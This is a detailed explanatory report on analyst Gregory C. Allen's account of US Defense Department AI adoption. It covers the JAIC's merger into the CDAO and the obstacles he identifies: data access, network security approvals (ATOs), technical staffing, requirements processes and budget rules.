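# Gregory C. Allen on Pentagon AI adoption after the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

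## Gregory Allen, the Joint AI Center and the 2022 merger

Gregory C. Allen is a policy analyst who writes and speaks on military artificial intelligence. From 2019 to 2022 he worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the central AI office of the US Department of Defense, and left as its director of strategy and policy. He spent the next four years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His main claim, set out at length in a 2023 paper, is that the department's own rules on data, networks, staff, requirements and budgets hold back military AI more than the technology does.

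In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into a larger body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, an abbreviation also used for the officer who heads it). The changes either office could make depended on how the Pentagon divides its work.

### Who buys, who fights and who coordinates

The military services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, recruit and train people and buy equipment. The combatant commands usually direct wars, using the forces and equipment the services supply. Each command is a headquarters that runs operations in a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for a function, such as cyber operations. The Office of the Secretary of Defense is above both the services and the commands. It includes the secretary, the deputy secretary and senior officials who each cover a subject, including under secretaries for research, acquisition and personnel, and a chief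 information officer (CIO) for networks and cybersecurity. These officials write policy for the whole department but own relatively little of what it uses.

A commander who needs new software therefore usually depends on a program office in one of the services to buy it and keep it running. The central AI office is a third party to that transaction. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told Allen at a 2024 CSIS event, *AI Transformation at the DOD*, that the services hold most of the infrastructure and investment, and that her office supplied shared platforms but generally left the choice of applications to people closer to the users. Allen noted that the department has about three million people and more than $800 billion a year, while the CDAO was asking for around $650 million in research and development money, less than a thousandth of the department's budget.

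A second event that year, CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), gave a working example. Captain Xavier Lugo of the CDAO said his customers were mostly services and program offices, and less so far the combatant commands. His team offered data labeling (marking up images and other data so that a model can learn from them) as a common service. Three programs that had begun in the JAIC and were moving to the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard used it. The Army then asked to join, which Lugo said brought its labeling work forward by 18 months to two years. None of them had to take part, which Allen summed up as "There's no 'thou shalt' in this story."

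### The JAIC's mandate and its place in the hierarchy

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the JAIC with a memo of June 27, 2018, and placed it under the CIO, Dana Deasy. The center was to develop common standards, tools, shared data and expertise for the whole department. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as oversight of almost all the AI work of the services and defense agencies, which overstated the arrangement. Shanahan required the services and agencies only to "coordinate" with the CIO on each AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, and they kept authority over smaller projects. Google's first contract for Project Maven, an effort to analyze surveillance video with AI, was worth $9 million and would have fallen below that threshold, although the company expected it to reach $250 million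 eventually.

The duty to coordinate gave the center less power than a veto would have. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, approved of this at the time. He said the process was "not an overly centralized" one and that the center would bring focus and shared tools for the services. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, also welcomed the center but called its initial funding "quite modest."

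The JAIC also ran its own projects, called National Mission Initiatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) defines these as large efforts to apply AI to a cluster of related, urgent problems that several services share, such as predictive maintenance, disaster relief and health. For example, one logistics team trained models on past maintenance records to predict which aircraft would spend unusually long in the workshop, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report also gives the JAIC's budget, which rose from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal year 2021. Over the same years, the center moved away from building AI itself and toward providing technical services, help with buying and advice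 for others.

Allen joined the JAIC early in this expansion. Stevens (2019), in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, announced the appointment in September 2019 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Allen had been an adjunct fellow and had written on China's AI strategy. He had earlier worked in market strategy at the space company Blue Origin. At the JAIC, he advised on the department's AI strategy and, according to a GovExec biography, handled relations with industry, universities, Congress and the press. He still held the job in December 2020, when Edwards (2020), in *Greg Allen*, reported his comments on the JAIC's new power to sign contracts itself.

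At some point after that he became director of strategy and policy. The Department of Defense's *JAIC 2.0 Organization* (2021), an October chart, lists strategy, policy, "human capital transformation" and international affairs under the Strategy and Policy Directorate. According to CSIS (2022), his work there included carrying out the department's AI strategy, personnel reform, AI ethics and governance, and talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. His later complaints about staffing thus concern a problem he had been responsible for trying to fix.

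The JAIC worked under the CIO from 2018 until the 2021 defense authorization act and under the deputy secretary from then on, so the merger did not raise its rank. The *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), part of that act, provided that the JAIC's director "shall report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense without intervening authority." The rule took effect on January 1, 2021 and ran for two years, with an option for the deputy secretary to extend it. GAO confirms that the department made the change. The Congressional Research Service instead dates the central AI office's move from the CIO to the deputy secretary to the creation of the CDAO in December 2021, which is about a year too late.

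The same act gave the JAIC its contracting power, with a $75 million ceiling on new contracts using funds from fiscal years 2021 to 2025. It also defined the JAIC to include "any successor to such Center," which probably explains some careful wording in the memos that followed.

### From three offices to one

On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a chief digital and AI officer who would report to her. The order, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), set February 1, 2022 as the start and June 1 as the deadline for full operation. Her adviser James Mitre had until January 15 to produce a plan.

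Hicks treated each existing office differently. The CDAO would be the "successor organization" to the JAIC, which let it inherit the direct reporting line that Congress had required. The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, many of them on short stints from private companies, had reported straight to the secretary of defense and would now have the CDAO as an "intervening supervisor." An earlier act required the chief data officer to report through the CIO, so Hicks made that post only "operationally aligned" with the new office and later told the CDAO to draft a change in the law.

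When the office opened on February 1, she added a fourth piece, the team behind Advana, a platform that pools and analyzes the department's data. The team moved over from the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. She also named John Sherman, the CIO, as acting head of the office. For a few months, the JAIC again worked under the CIO, though he now led it as the new office's acting head.

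| Office | Reporting line at the end of 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Deputy secretary | The CDAO took over its powers in February 2022; the center ceased to exist on June 1 |
| Defense Digital Service | Secretary of defense | Under the CDAO from February; no longer a separate body from June 1 |
| Chief data officer | CIO, by law | Supporting staff moved to the CDAO in February; the officer still reported through the CIO |
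| Advana | Comptroller | Team and platform moved to the CDAO |

The merger went further than officials had first described. In December they said three offices would keep their leaders and report to a common boss, and JAIC officials told GAO that only the reporting structure would change. By March a senior JAIC official expected the center to close by the end of the fiscal year in September. In May, Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS* (2022) reported that the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Advana office would all end as independent bodies on June 1, with their staff spread through the CDAO. The CDAO's first permanent head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, had never worked in the Pentagon, and admitted he did not yet know which "levers" to pull.

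A second memo of February 1, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), left some of those powers with other offices. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud and networks, and the under secretary for personnel kept personnel programs. The under secretary for research kept AI policy up to the early prototype stage, and the CDAO led adoption after that. The new office could help set requirements for infrastructure and ask for waivers from rules that hindered it, but the officials responsible for those rules would decide whether to grant them. Two of Allen's main complaints, slow network approval and scarce technical staff, concern areas that the merger left outside the CDAO.

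The chief data officer's awkward position took longer to resolve. Hicks did not make the CDAO the chief data officer as well until the office's permanent charter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). The charter also canceled the founding memos of the JAIC and the CDAO. Hicks's successor moved the office down a level in 2025.

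### The case for the merger and the first reactions

In December 2021, a senior defense official gave reporters the department's reasons for the merger on condition of anonymity. The three original offices had each been working "as if the others don't exist," the official said in remarks that Federal News Network published. Their work was poorly integrated, and nobody could set priorities across it because nobody could see where it overlapped or left gaps. According to Nextgov's *DOD to Hire First-Ever Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021), the official denied wanting "a new management layer" and compared the offices to successful startups that needed a late round of funding and someone to combine them. The practical goal was a common set of data, software and AI tools, above all for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link sensors and commanders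 across the services.

GAO's March 2022 audit gives this diagnosis some independent support. The auditors surveyed staff at 39 organizations and found that the department had not finished its guidance on AI responsibilities. None of its nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources involved. But GAO examined the whole department, including the military services, and merging a few offices around the secretary would not by itself coordinate the Army's or the Navy's projects.

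Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director (a different Shanahan founded it), approved of the merger. He told Tadjdeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Warfare*, that the three organizations had pursued similar goals but had not always been well aligned, and that a single head could reduce Hicks's workload. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's departing chief technology officer, was also glad. In a LinkedIn post reported by MeriTalk, he described the change as a normal stage in the life of a startup.

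The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, gave a more qualified endorsement in *Two Cheers for the Department of Defense's New Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper argued that preparing data takes up most of the work of developing an algorithm, and that the JAIC could not compel the services to share their data. The center also split its efforts between writing algorithms and helping others write them. Putting AI and data under one official might ease both problems, provided the deputy secretary backed that official against reluctant services. CFR's 2022 follow-up, *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence*, was more favorable to the merger and more critical of the JAIC, which had arguably done too little policy or engineering work to lead on policy or algorithms. It warned that if later leaders cared less about AI, there would be no separate AI center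 to keep attention on it.

The sharpest objection came from an unnamed official in The Record's *DoD names head of new office managing data and artificial intelligence efforts*, who argued that private companies had learned to keep technology close to their leaders and that "nesting" these offices under a new one did the opposite. This was plainly right about the Defense Digital Service, which lost the direct line to the secretary that its leaders believed let them work fast. The objection applies less clearly to the JAIC. Its director would have dropped a level under the December plan, but once the center dissolved into the CDAO, the department's lead AI official again reported directly to Hicks.

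### Allen after the JAIC

Allen announced on March 18, 2022, that he was leaving, about two weeks after Mulchandani did. The chief data officer, David Spirk, also announced his departure that month, and the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, announced his retirement in May. The office that replaced the JAIC began without several leaders of the organizations merged into it.

In April Allen joined CSIS as head of a new project on AI governance. A year later he was directing its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023). He announced that he was leaving on April 16, 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and handed the program to Aalok Mehta. His current position is unconfirmed.

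No statement by Allen for or against the merger has surfaced. His former colleagues Shanahan and Mulchandani approved of it, but that does not show what he thought. His closest comment came at his July 2024 event with Plumb, where he called the CDAO "relatively still a very young organization" in a story that had begun almost ten years earlier. He was more forthcoming about his time in the department, recalling how hard it had been for a promising algorithm from a private company to gain any access to the Pentagon's networks or data.

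## Data, network approval and technical staff as barriers

In *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager...*, which CSIS published in May 2023, Allen argues that a military AI project needs six things: a mission that matters, data, computing infrastructure with network access, technical talent, feedback from users, and a budget that continues after development. Lacking any one of them, he argues, is enough to make a project fail. He says some of the difficulties come from AI itself and also affect private companies, but he calls those specific to the Defense Department "by far, the most significant."

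He opens with a July 2022 news article about two volunteer software engineers who built a computer vision program that helped a Ukrainian army unit find camouflaged targets. According to the article, they worked directly with the soldiers, revised the program based on their feedback, and had it in use within weeks. Pentagon software routinely takes years, even without AI. In DefenseScoop's *‘It’s about the DOD’*, an interview about the paper, Allen said the engineers' speed surprised him and convinced him that much of the Pentagon's delay "is not about AI." One reason he gave was that Ukrainian developers do not need an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that software must have before it may run on a Pentagon network.

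The story shows that a small team can build useful military AI quickly. It is weaker as a comparison between two systems. The volunteers served one unit in a war for national survival, and Allen does not report how reliable or secure their program was, or how many similar Ukrainian projects failed.

### Allen's evidence and his funder

Allen drew on his three years in the department, a private roundtable, and dozens of interviews with people from the department, allied countries and industry. Many spoke on condition of anonymity, which probably made them franker about their own organizations but means readers cannot check most of the examples. He did not take a sample of projects, record how long each obstacle delayed them, or compare successes with failures. His evidence is enough to show that the obstacles exist and how they work, but not that they cause more delay than immature technology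 does, which is his central claim.

Applied Intuition, a California company that sells software for developing and testing autonomous vehicles, funded the paper, as Allen discloses at the end. In its undated announcement *Expanding Applied’s National Security & Defense Advisory Board*, the company described a growing government team and a board of defense experts to guide its dealings with the Pentagon. Its defense business has since expanded. In March 2026 it announced a data program for the Navy, and two months later Applied Intuition (2026) announced that the CDAO itself had chosen it to build the platform for Autonomy Factory, a program to speed up the testing and fielding of autonomous systems. Nothing shows that the company influenced Allen's conclusions, but it stood to gain if the Pentagon bought commercial AI faster.

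### Choosing a problem that AI can solve

Allen first asks what problem a project is meant to solve and why AI is the right tool. He illustrates this with a car factory that makes 10 engines and 100 wheels a month, which is enough wheels for 25 cars but only enough engines for 10. If a new AI system triples wheel production to 300, the factory still makes 10 cars, because engines are the bottleneck.

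The same reasoning applies to air power. In RAND wargames for the Air Force, a common worry was that long-range missiles would destroy runways and fuel tanks. If so, making fighters stealthier may do little to change the result. Managers should therefore find what limits the whole mission before they consider AI, and then ask whether AI is good at that task.

Maxar, a satellite company, uses AI in a way that passes both tests. Maxar estimates that an analyst would need 85 years to identify every object in one day of its images. Its AI picks out images for people to look at, so it relieves a real shortage and people can catch its mistakes. Allen's contrasting example is an "AI commander," an idea that excited some US and Chinese military circles after the AlphaGo system beat the world champion at Go. AlphaGo could practice against itself almost without limit because a computer can reproduce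 Go exactly. War simulations are only approximate, so a system trained in one might learn to exploit its flaws instead of learning tactics.

If a project needs all six inputs on Allen's list, as in the factory example, improving one may achieve nothing by itself. Faster security approval, for instance, does not help a team that has no usable data. Needing all six also makes the barriers hard to rank from interviews, since people tend to remember the one that stopped them.

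### Labeled data and Project Maven

Allen wrote that the vast majority of the department's AI projects would use supervised learning, in which people label examples and the model learns to predict the labels. A system for satellite images needs tens of thousands of labeled examples for each class of object, such as "vehicle," and for each subclass, such as the Russian T-72 tank. Labelers may tag a whole image, draw a box around each object or mark its exact pixels, but they must label consistently.

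The training examples also have to match the conditions in which the military will use the system. Project Maven, the department's video-analysis effort, gathered much of its data over deserts in Africa and the Middle East. A former official told Allen that a model trained on clear, sunny desert scenes performs worse in snow. A model picks up any pattern that separates the labels in its training images, even one in the background. Allen cites a University of Washington experiment in which a classifier learned to use snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, because every wolf in its training images stood in snow and no husky did.

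This is a limit of the technology, although fixing it depends on money and access to new data. The military also has to prepare for wars in places where it has never fought, and some of the data it would need may not exist until the fighting starts.

Allen took his figures on Maven's labeling from Colin Carroll, who joined the project soon after its launch in 2017 and later became the JAIC's chief operating officer. In Acquisition Talk's *In the fight* (2022), a podcast interview, Carroll said Maven employed 400 labelers working eight-hour shifts and had a research and development budget of $257 million a year. He said about $100 million of that went to the development platform, which included acquiring, organizing and labeling data, and that no other program in the department came close.

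Allen introduced Carroll only as a former defense official. By the time of the interview, Carroll was director of government relations at Applied Intuition, which funded Allen's paper. He had worked on Maven and knew its spending firsthand, so his job is little reason to doubt the figures. But he also said his company was trying to persuade program managers to take data collection seriously, and Allen should have told readers that.

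The interview supports Allen's thesis more strongly than the figures he quoted. Carroll said Maven had labeled more than 100 million frames and never made them available to the rest of the department, which he called its biggest failure and blamed partly on personalities. He also described autonomous vehicle programs that had collected no data because recordings from existing vehicles stayed on board or at a local training center. Program managers had little reason to spend their own budgets on data that would mainly help other programs.

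Even data that exists may be hard to obtain. A contractor may own it, or another part of the department may control it. Some maintenance teams still keep records on paper. One senior executive told Allen that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements was "the number one thing I spend my time on."

Maven has since become much better known, and Katrina Manson published a book about it in 2026. In a podcast about the book, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI was allowing US forces to strike Iran at unprecedented speed and scale. He added that the public debate lacked basic facts about which systems the forces were using and how well they worked. Wartime use on that scale shows that the barriers can be overcome, but not how much they delayed the systems.

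### What general-purpose models changed

Allen's account of labeling fits office work less well than it did in 2023. Developers train general-purpose language models on huge, mostly unlabeled collections of text before any customer uses them, so an official who wants a document summarized does not first need thousands of labeled summaries. GenAI.mil is the department's platform for such models. By July 2026 it had 1.3 million users, who had built more than 100,000 agents, or programs that carry out tasks for them, according to an interview with the department's CIO, Kirsten Davies, in Nextgov/FCW's *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (2026). These numbers measure use rather than benefit, but they show that the department can give a large workforce access to AI when one shared service suits many kinds of jobs.

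Labeled data still matters for specialized sensors. A system that must tell one tank from another on radar needs suitable examples, and testers need labeled examples from realistic conditions to measure its errors.

Disputes over data rights have continued in a new form. A department instruction that took effect in September 2026 bars staff from entering non-public code or technical documents into unapproved outside AI tools. For approved tools, the department wants contracts to guarantee that suppliers will not use government data or prompts to train outside models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

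### How software gets onto a Pentagon network

The department's information network consists of 15,000 separate networked environments across 46 commands, services and agencies. An authorizing official, usually a senior leader, decides whether each system may run on a given part of it. Katherine Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traced the process for a first approval:

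1. The program manager finds an official with authority over that kind of system and time to review it.
2. The program decides how sensitive the system's data is, which determines how strict the security requirements will be.
3. The program selects security controls from a federal catalog of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military systems.
4. Contractors put the controls in place and document them.
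5. Assessors review the documents and sometimes inspect the system itself.
6. The official accepts the remaining risk and issues an ATO, asks for more evidence, or refuses.

An approval can last up to three years, but a significant change to the software may require another review.

This is especially awkward for AI. Much of the department's data may not leave government networks, so developers must bring their tools to the data, and every tool needs approval before work can start. A senior leader told Allen, "These challenges with ATOs are eating us alive." A developer elsewhere can download TensorFlow, a free framework for building AI models, and begin at once. According to Allen, permission to install it on a Pentagon network may take months and would probably not cover later versions. AI models also need frequent retraining, but the approval rules discourage changes.

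Allen's estimate of 6 to 18 months for an ATO comes from experts at the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other federal agencies. It covers the whole government, and he notes that some people think military AI takes longer. Three years later, Katherine Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. Estimates differ partly because program managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from the day a complete file arrives. One cybersecurity firm reviewed 20 of its own projects and found that approval took up to 36 months. Allen's range is therefore plausible, but nobody can say with confidence whether approvals have become faster since he wrote.

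Authorizing officials have good reason to be slow. One interviewee told Allen that wrongly saying yes can damage an official's career much more easily than wrongly saying no. Katherine Carroll attributes this to federal law, which holds these officials accountable for security breaches, whereas until recently nothing held them accountable for delay. Delay can also harm security. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's CIO, complained that a system with a three-year approval might go without updates and end up insecure.

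Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) argue in *The ATO Bottleneck* that slow approval is rarely one party's fault and that vendors and program managers are often unprepared. Letteer used to be the Marine Corps' authorizing official and may be inclined to defend the role, but Katherine Carroll also found that programs sometimes submit incomplete files. Often they could not have known what to submit. The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials with different paperwork, and some keep their forms on internal websites that outsiders cannot open. Carroll concludes that, for a new company, much of the delay comes before anyone assesses the software. In *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, a study of the Air Force based partly on interviews, Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025) found another bottleneck where one official had to sign off on every decision.

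### What a continuous ATO shortens

An ordinary ATO covers a particular version of a system and the changes planned for it. A continuous ATO approves the way a team builds and tests its software, so the team can release any update that passes the agreed tests. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using one in 2018. Under a 2022 department memo, continuous ATOs have no expiration date as long as the team monitors its risks in real time. Organizations that use Platform One, an Air Force development platform, told CSIS they could release updates more than ten times a day.

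The first approval takes as long as before, as Allen said in 2023. Katherine Carroll reached the same conclusion about the department's 2024 criteria for continuous ATOs. A team can avoid much of the initial wait by working on an approved platform, if its software fits there. The approval also has to cover the network where the military will use the software. For example, an Air Force program office may develop software for a surveillance drone on its own network, but several combatant commands may then run it on theirs.

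Allen describes two ways to avoid the process. The department can remove the classified parts of its data and give contractors the rest, or it can let contractors run the whole system and buy only the data it produces, as the Navy's Task Force 59 did. Both are faster, but systems outside the department's networks are hard to connect to its weapons and classified data.

### Approval reforms since 2023

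The department's leaders now accept much of Allen's complaint. The CDAO's *Operation Vulcan Logic*, a page about the office's faster approval method, calls the ATO process "often opaque" and "time-consuming." In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then acting CIO, announced Software Fast Track, a program that would use AI tools to shorten a wait that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate* described as "months or years." Breaking Defense reported that the program was supposed to replace ATOs altogether. That September the Pentagon CIO's office announced a new framework for managing cyber risk, based on automation and continuous monitoring.

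ATOs remained in use after both announcements. In July 2026 Davies, Arrington's successor, said that the department was still revising the process and that one part of the department would not necessarily accept another's approval. Congress had tried to address a related problem in December 2024 by ordering a directory of authorizing officials within 270 days, a provision now in the U.S. Code. In August 2026, almost a year after that deadline, Katherine Carroll wrote that program managers still had no central directory and had to ask around.

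Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which set deadlines for authorizing officials. Carroll considers it the only reform that changes their incentives, because it also allows appeals against delays and requires officials to explain delays in writing. The deadlines may be narrower than Carroll's description of them as department-wide suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, they apply to "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications," which might exclude software that runs on a drone. The department added its own rules on data and ATOs in January 2026.

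The Army's Project Gatekeeper is a more direct attempt to help new companies. It is designed to let them submit code even before they have a contract, and an AI system would check that code in an isolated environment. The project aims to assess and accredit code in minutes instead of months, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*. It had not yet started when officials described it in October 2026, so they had no results to report. The Army's acting CIO, Gabe Chiulli, said some Army organizations would not even talk to a vendor that lacked an ATO.

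Some newer rules add work. Under the September 2026 instruction, a person must approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to security or safety, and teams must record which models they used. Both requirements are reasonable, but they make it harder to predict whether the total burden will fall.

### Technical staff

The first staffing barrier Allen describes is pay. New computer science PhDs with AI skills could reportedly earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in industry, so junior technical staff at private companies often made more than twice as much as a four-star general or admiral. In 2021, US universities produced fewer than 2,000 computer science PhDs, and fewer than 0.7 percent of them, or fewer than 14 people, went into government. Allen acknowledges that not every AI job needs a PhD and that some experts care about more than money.

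Allen also argues that the department wastes the experts it does hire. One AI specialist with a PhD had more than 40 direct reports and had to write a performance review for each of them every six months. Another organization hired a developer to build AI and then assigned that person to oversee contractors, because "the government doesn't write code." The Army often put its data analysts in budget and planning jobs because those were the vacancies it had. Even willing managers could get bad advice from human resources staff who did not understand the special rules for hiring AI experts.

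These are anecdotes, and Allen does not estimate how common such cases were. Colin Carroll offered a similar one about the JAIC, where Allen had worked on personnel reform. Carroll recalled that it had about 300 people when he left, and said, "I couldn't tell you what 200 of those people did." He thought this was partly because the center had taken on about 150 of them during the pandemic. If he was even roughly right, hiring more people would not have solved the problem.

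Security clearance delays are the best-documented part of the staffing problem. Several interviewees told Allen that a new expert might wait more than a year for the clearance needed to do the job. GAO has since found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances increased from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. That finding covers the whole government, not AI staff in particular, but it suggests this barrier has worsened since Allen wrote.

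The shortage also slows network approval. Katherine Carroll found that assessors sometimes ask for physical hardware documents that make no sense for cloud services, and she expects AI systems to cause more such confusion. Few people understand the software, the threats to it and the approval rules all at once. Davies said in July 2026 that the department was working on a plan to hire for skills and wanted to drop degree requirements. That could bring in more candidates, but they would still need clearances and managers who knew how to use their skills.

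## User feedback, acquisition and budgets as barriers

A project with good data, network access and skilled staff can still fail if its developers rarely meet the people who will use it, or if nobody has budgeted to buy it. Allen covers these problems in the last two of his six questions and blames both on a purchasing system built for ships, aircraft and other hardware. Unlike shipbuilders, AI developers have to keep changing their product after the military starts using it, because the data and the enemy's tactics change.

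### Requirements set years ahead

Until a reform that began in 2025, the military mainly turned needs into purchases through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which the Joint Staff identified gaps in what the forces could do and approved formal requirements for filling them. Allen grants that JCIDS helped equipment from different services work together, prevented some duplication and made clear who was responsible for what. But in his 2023 paper for CSIS he calls it "utterly unrealistic" to expect officials to set accurate requirements for an AI system and then leave those requirements unchanged for several years.

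People who had managed AI programs told Allen that they often discovered critical requirements long after the contractor had started work. A former official said contractors tend to talk to users briefly, then return months or years later with a tool that does not fit the job. Users are part of the problem because they are busy, may see helping developers as extra work, and can struggle to describe their needs in terms an engineer can use. Looser requirements would not solve that, so Allen also wants developers to bring their software to military exercises and try it out with the combatant commands.

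### Why the color of money matters

The Pentagon decides what to fund through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution. Each appropriation has a "color," a legal category that limits what it may pay for. Research money pays for development, procurement money for buying equipment in quantity, and operations and maintenance money for running it. Spending one kind on another's purpose is generally illegal. A research organization, for example, needs construction money for a major new building.

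Different organizations also hold these funds. Laboratories and research agencies develop technology, program offices buy it, and combatant commands use it. This division suits a submarine, which passes from design to production to service at fairly clear points. Allen says the system does a reasonable job of keeping spending under the control of elected officials and giving large projects steady funding.

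Software has no clear points where development ends and operation begins, and at a technology company the people who run a product usually keep developing it too. Pentagon officials who tried to work this way told Allen that colleagues saw them as encroaching on other organizations' responsibilities.

The hardest step is the transition, when a technology moves from its developers to an organization that will buy and maintain it. It usually moves into a program of record, a project with an approved requirement and its own continuing place in the budget. Without one, a company may please its military users and still get no large order. The head of a major AI company told Allen that he had instructed his staff not to pursue defense work because "you never make any money."

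### Task Force 59

US Naval Forces Central Command, which runs naval operations in the Middle East, set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring drones and AI into its fleet quickly. Almost all of the task force's money was for operations and maintenance, and it generally could not spend that money on research. It could legally buy services, so contractors owned and operated many of the drones and other sensors, ran the AI on commercial cloud computers, and sold the Navy the data.

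This avoided two barriers. The software needed no ATO because it stayed off Pentagon networks, and data traveled only one way, from the companies to the Navy. Because the task force was paying for data, the companies could keep redesigning their drones without the Navy breaking the rule against funding research from its operations budget.

Every 90 days, the task force held an exercise in which sailors tried out the systems. An official with direct knowledge of the work told Allen that the companies changed their hardware every month and their software every week between exercises, and that during an exercise they could change hardware within a week and software within a day. They were watching real users and had a deadline at most three months away. An ordinary ATO takes 6 to 18 months, or two to six of these cycles, so a company waiting for one could have missed several rounds of feedback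 before its first exercise.

The official's figures show how fast the companies changed their products. Allen does not report how much better the drones became, what the data cost, or how the results compared with those of an ordinary Navy program.

By May 2023, when Allen published his paper, no large orders had followed. The Navy would have had to place them, but it had not set up a program office to buy the systems. Creating one, or changing an existing office's plans, would have meant going through the requirements and budget processes, probably for years. The method that let Task Force 59 move fast had also kept it outside the organizations that make large purchases. The rest of the military could not simply copy that method, because some work is too closely tied to government functions for a contractor to own and run.

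The drones stayed in use. In September 2024, Allen moderated a CSIS panel, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. Schuyler Moore, the task force's former chief strategy officer, said there that the fleet was testing or operating many unmanned vessels.

### Congress and the software budget

In 2020 the Defense Department launched a more flexible budget category for software. According to Allen, Congress approved 16 programs for a first trial but approved none of those the department tried to add in its budget requests for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Senate defense appropriators wanted more detailed data on how programs were using the money and whether the flexibility helped them manage better.

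Allen called this caution "penny-wise and pound-foolish." He argued that the existing budget system wastes far more money than Congress would lose through weaker oversight of the new one. He may be right, but he gave no estimate of either loss, and the senators were asking for data that could test his claim. He advised program managers to assume they would not get the flexible money and to persuade other offices early to budget for their part of the work.

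### Four requests to the Senate

Allen promised a second paper with recommendations. He gave Congress a short version of his own on December 6, 2023, when the Senate held an AI Insight Forum on national security. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* confirms the date and lists him among those present. Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, told the senators that the military did not need to wait for a future breakthrough in AI, and made four requests:

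1. Fund shared computing infrastructure. Each program of record normally supplies its own, so command centers fill up with one-of-a-kind systems that struggle to exchange data. Allen wanted more services, or the whole department, to have something like the Air Force's Platform One.
2. Choose a few high-priority uses of AI and create programs of record for them. He suggested the cheap autonomous drones in Replicator, a program the Pentagon had just announced.
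3. Make it easier for combatant commands to help develop and test systems. The rules on staffing and money left them little room to give feedback, and discouraged them from sharing the operational data that developers need.
4. Create career paths that reward technical skill. The services mostly promote people for abilities they have needed for decades, and few of their career tracks value work on AI, data or software.

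The second request is in some tension with Allen's other arguments, because a new program of record would have to go through the processes he criticizes. He acknowledged that the approach needed improvement, but thought AI projects outside it usually struggled to survive beyond development, as Task Force 59's experience suggested.

Allen also asked for more money. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, named more funding for defense AI as a point of consensus at the forum. Allen thought money and reform had to go together. At his March 2024 CSIS event, he compared extra funding to turning up the water pressure in a kinked hose, and reform to taking out the kinks.

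### What Allen asked officials in 2024

At both events, Allen kept asking who would pay for a tool after a successful trial. His guest in March was Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the CDAO's Global Information Dominance Experiments. The experiments brought software engineers and combatant commands together every 90 days, whereas normal military exercises happen every 12 to 18 months. Allen pointed out that many service members change jobs every two years. In that time they might see one normal exercise or eight of these experiments.

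Strohmeyer said the experiments had produced a first working version of the Pentagon's system for linking commanders across the services. Allen asked whether it now had a permanent program of record. Strohmeyer replied the CDAO would act somewhat like a program office, and that a newly passed appropriations bill would let it expand the work. When Allen asked how commands would keep language models they had liked in a trial, he got a similar answer. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, said officials had not settled whether individual programs should buy their own models.

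Jason Brown, another guest, had worked with Allen at the JAIC and now ran the defense business of Applied Intuition, the company that funded Allen's 2023 paper. He said the Pentagon's special offices for commercial technology had been critical in getting his company started there, but he agreed with Allen that lasting sales at scale depended on programs of record.

In September, Allen asked the chief technology officers of Central Command, the Navy and the Army chief of staff similar questions. Moore, by then at Central Command, described testing new software every 90 days, starting with target selection. Her team ran each tool alongside the existing phone calls and emailed PDFs until users trusted it. One user told her that a data transfer that had taken 50 people four hours now took a single click.

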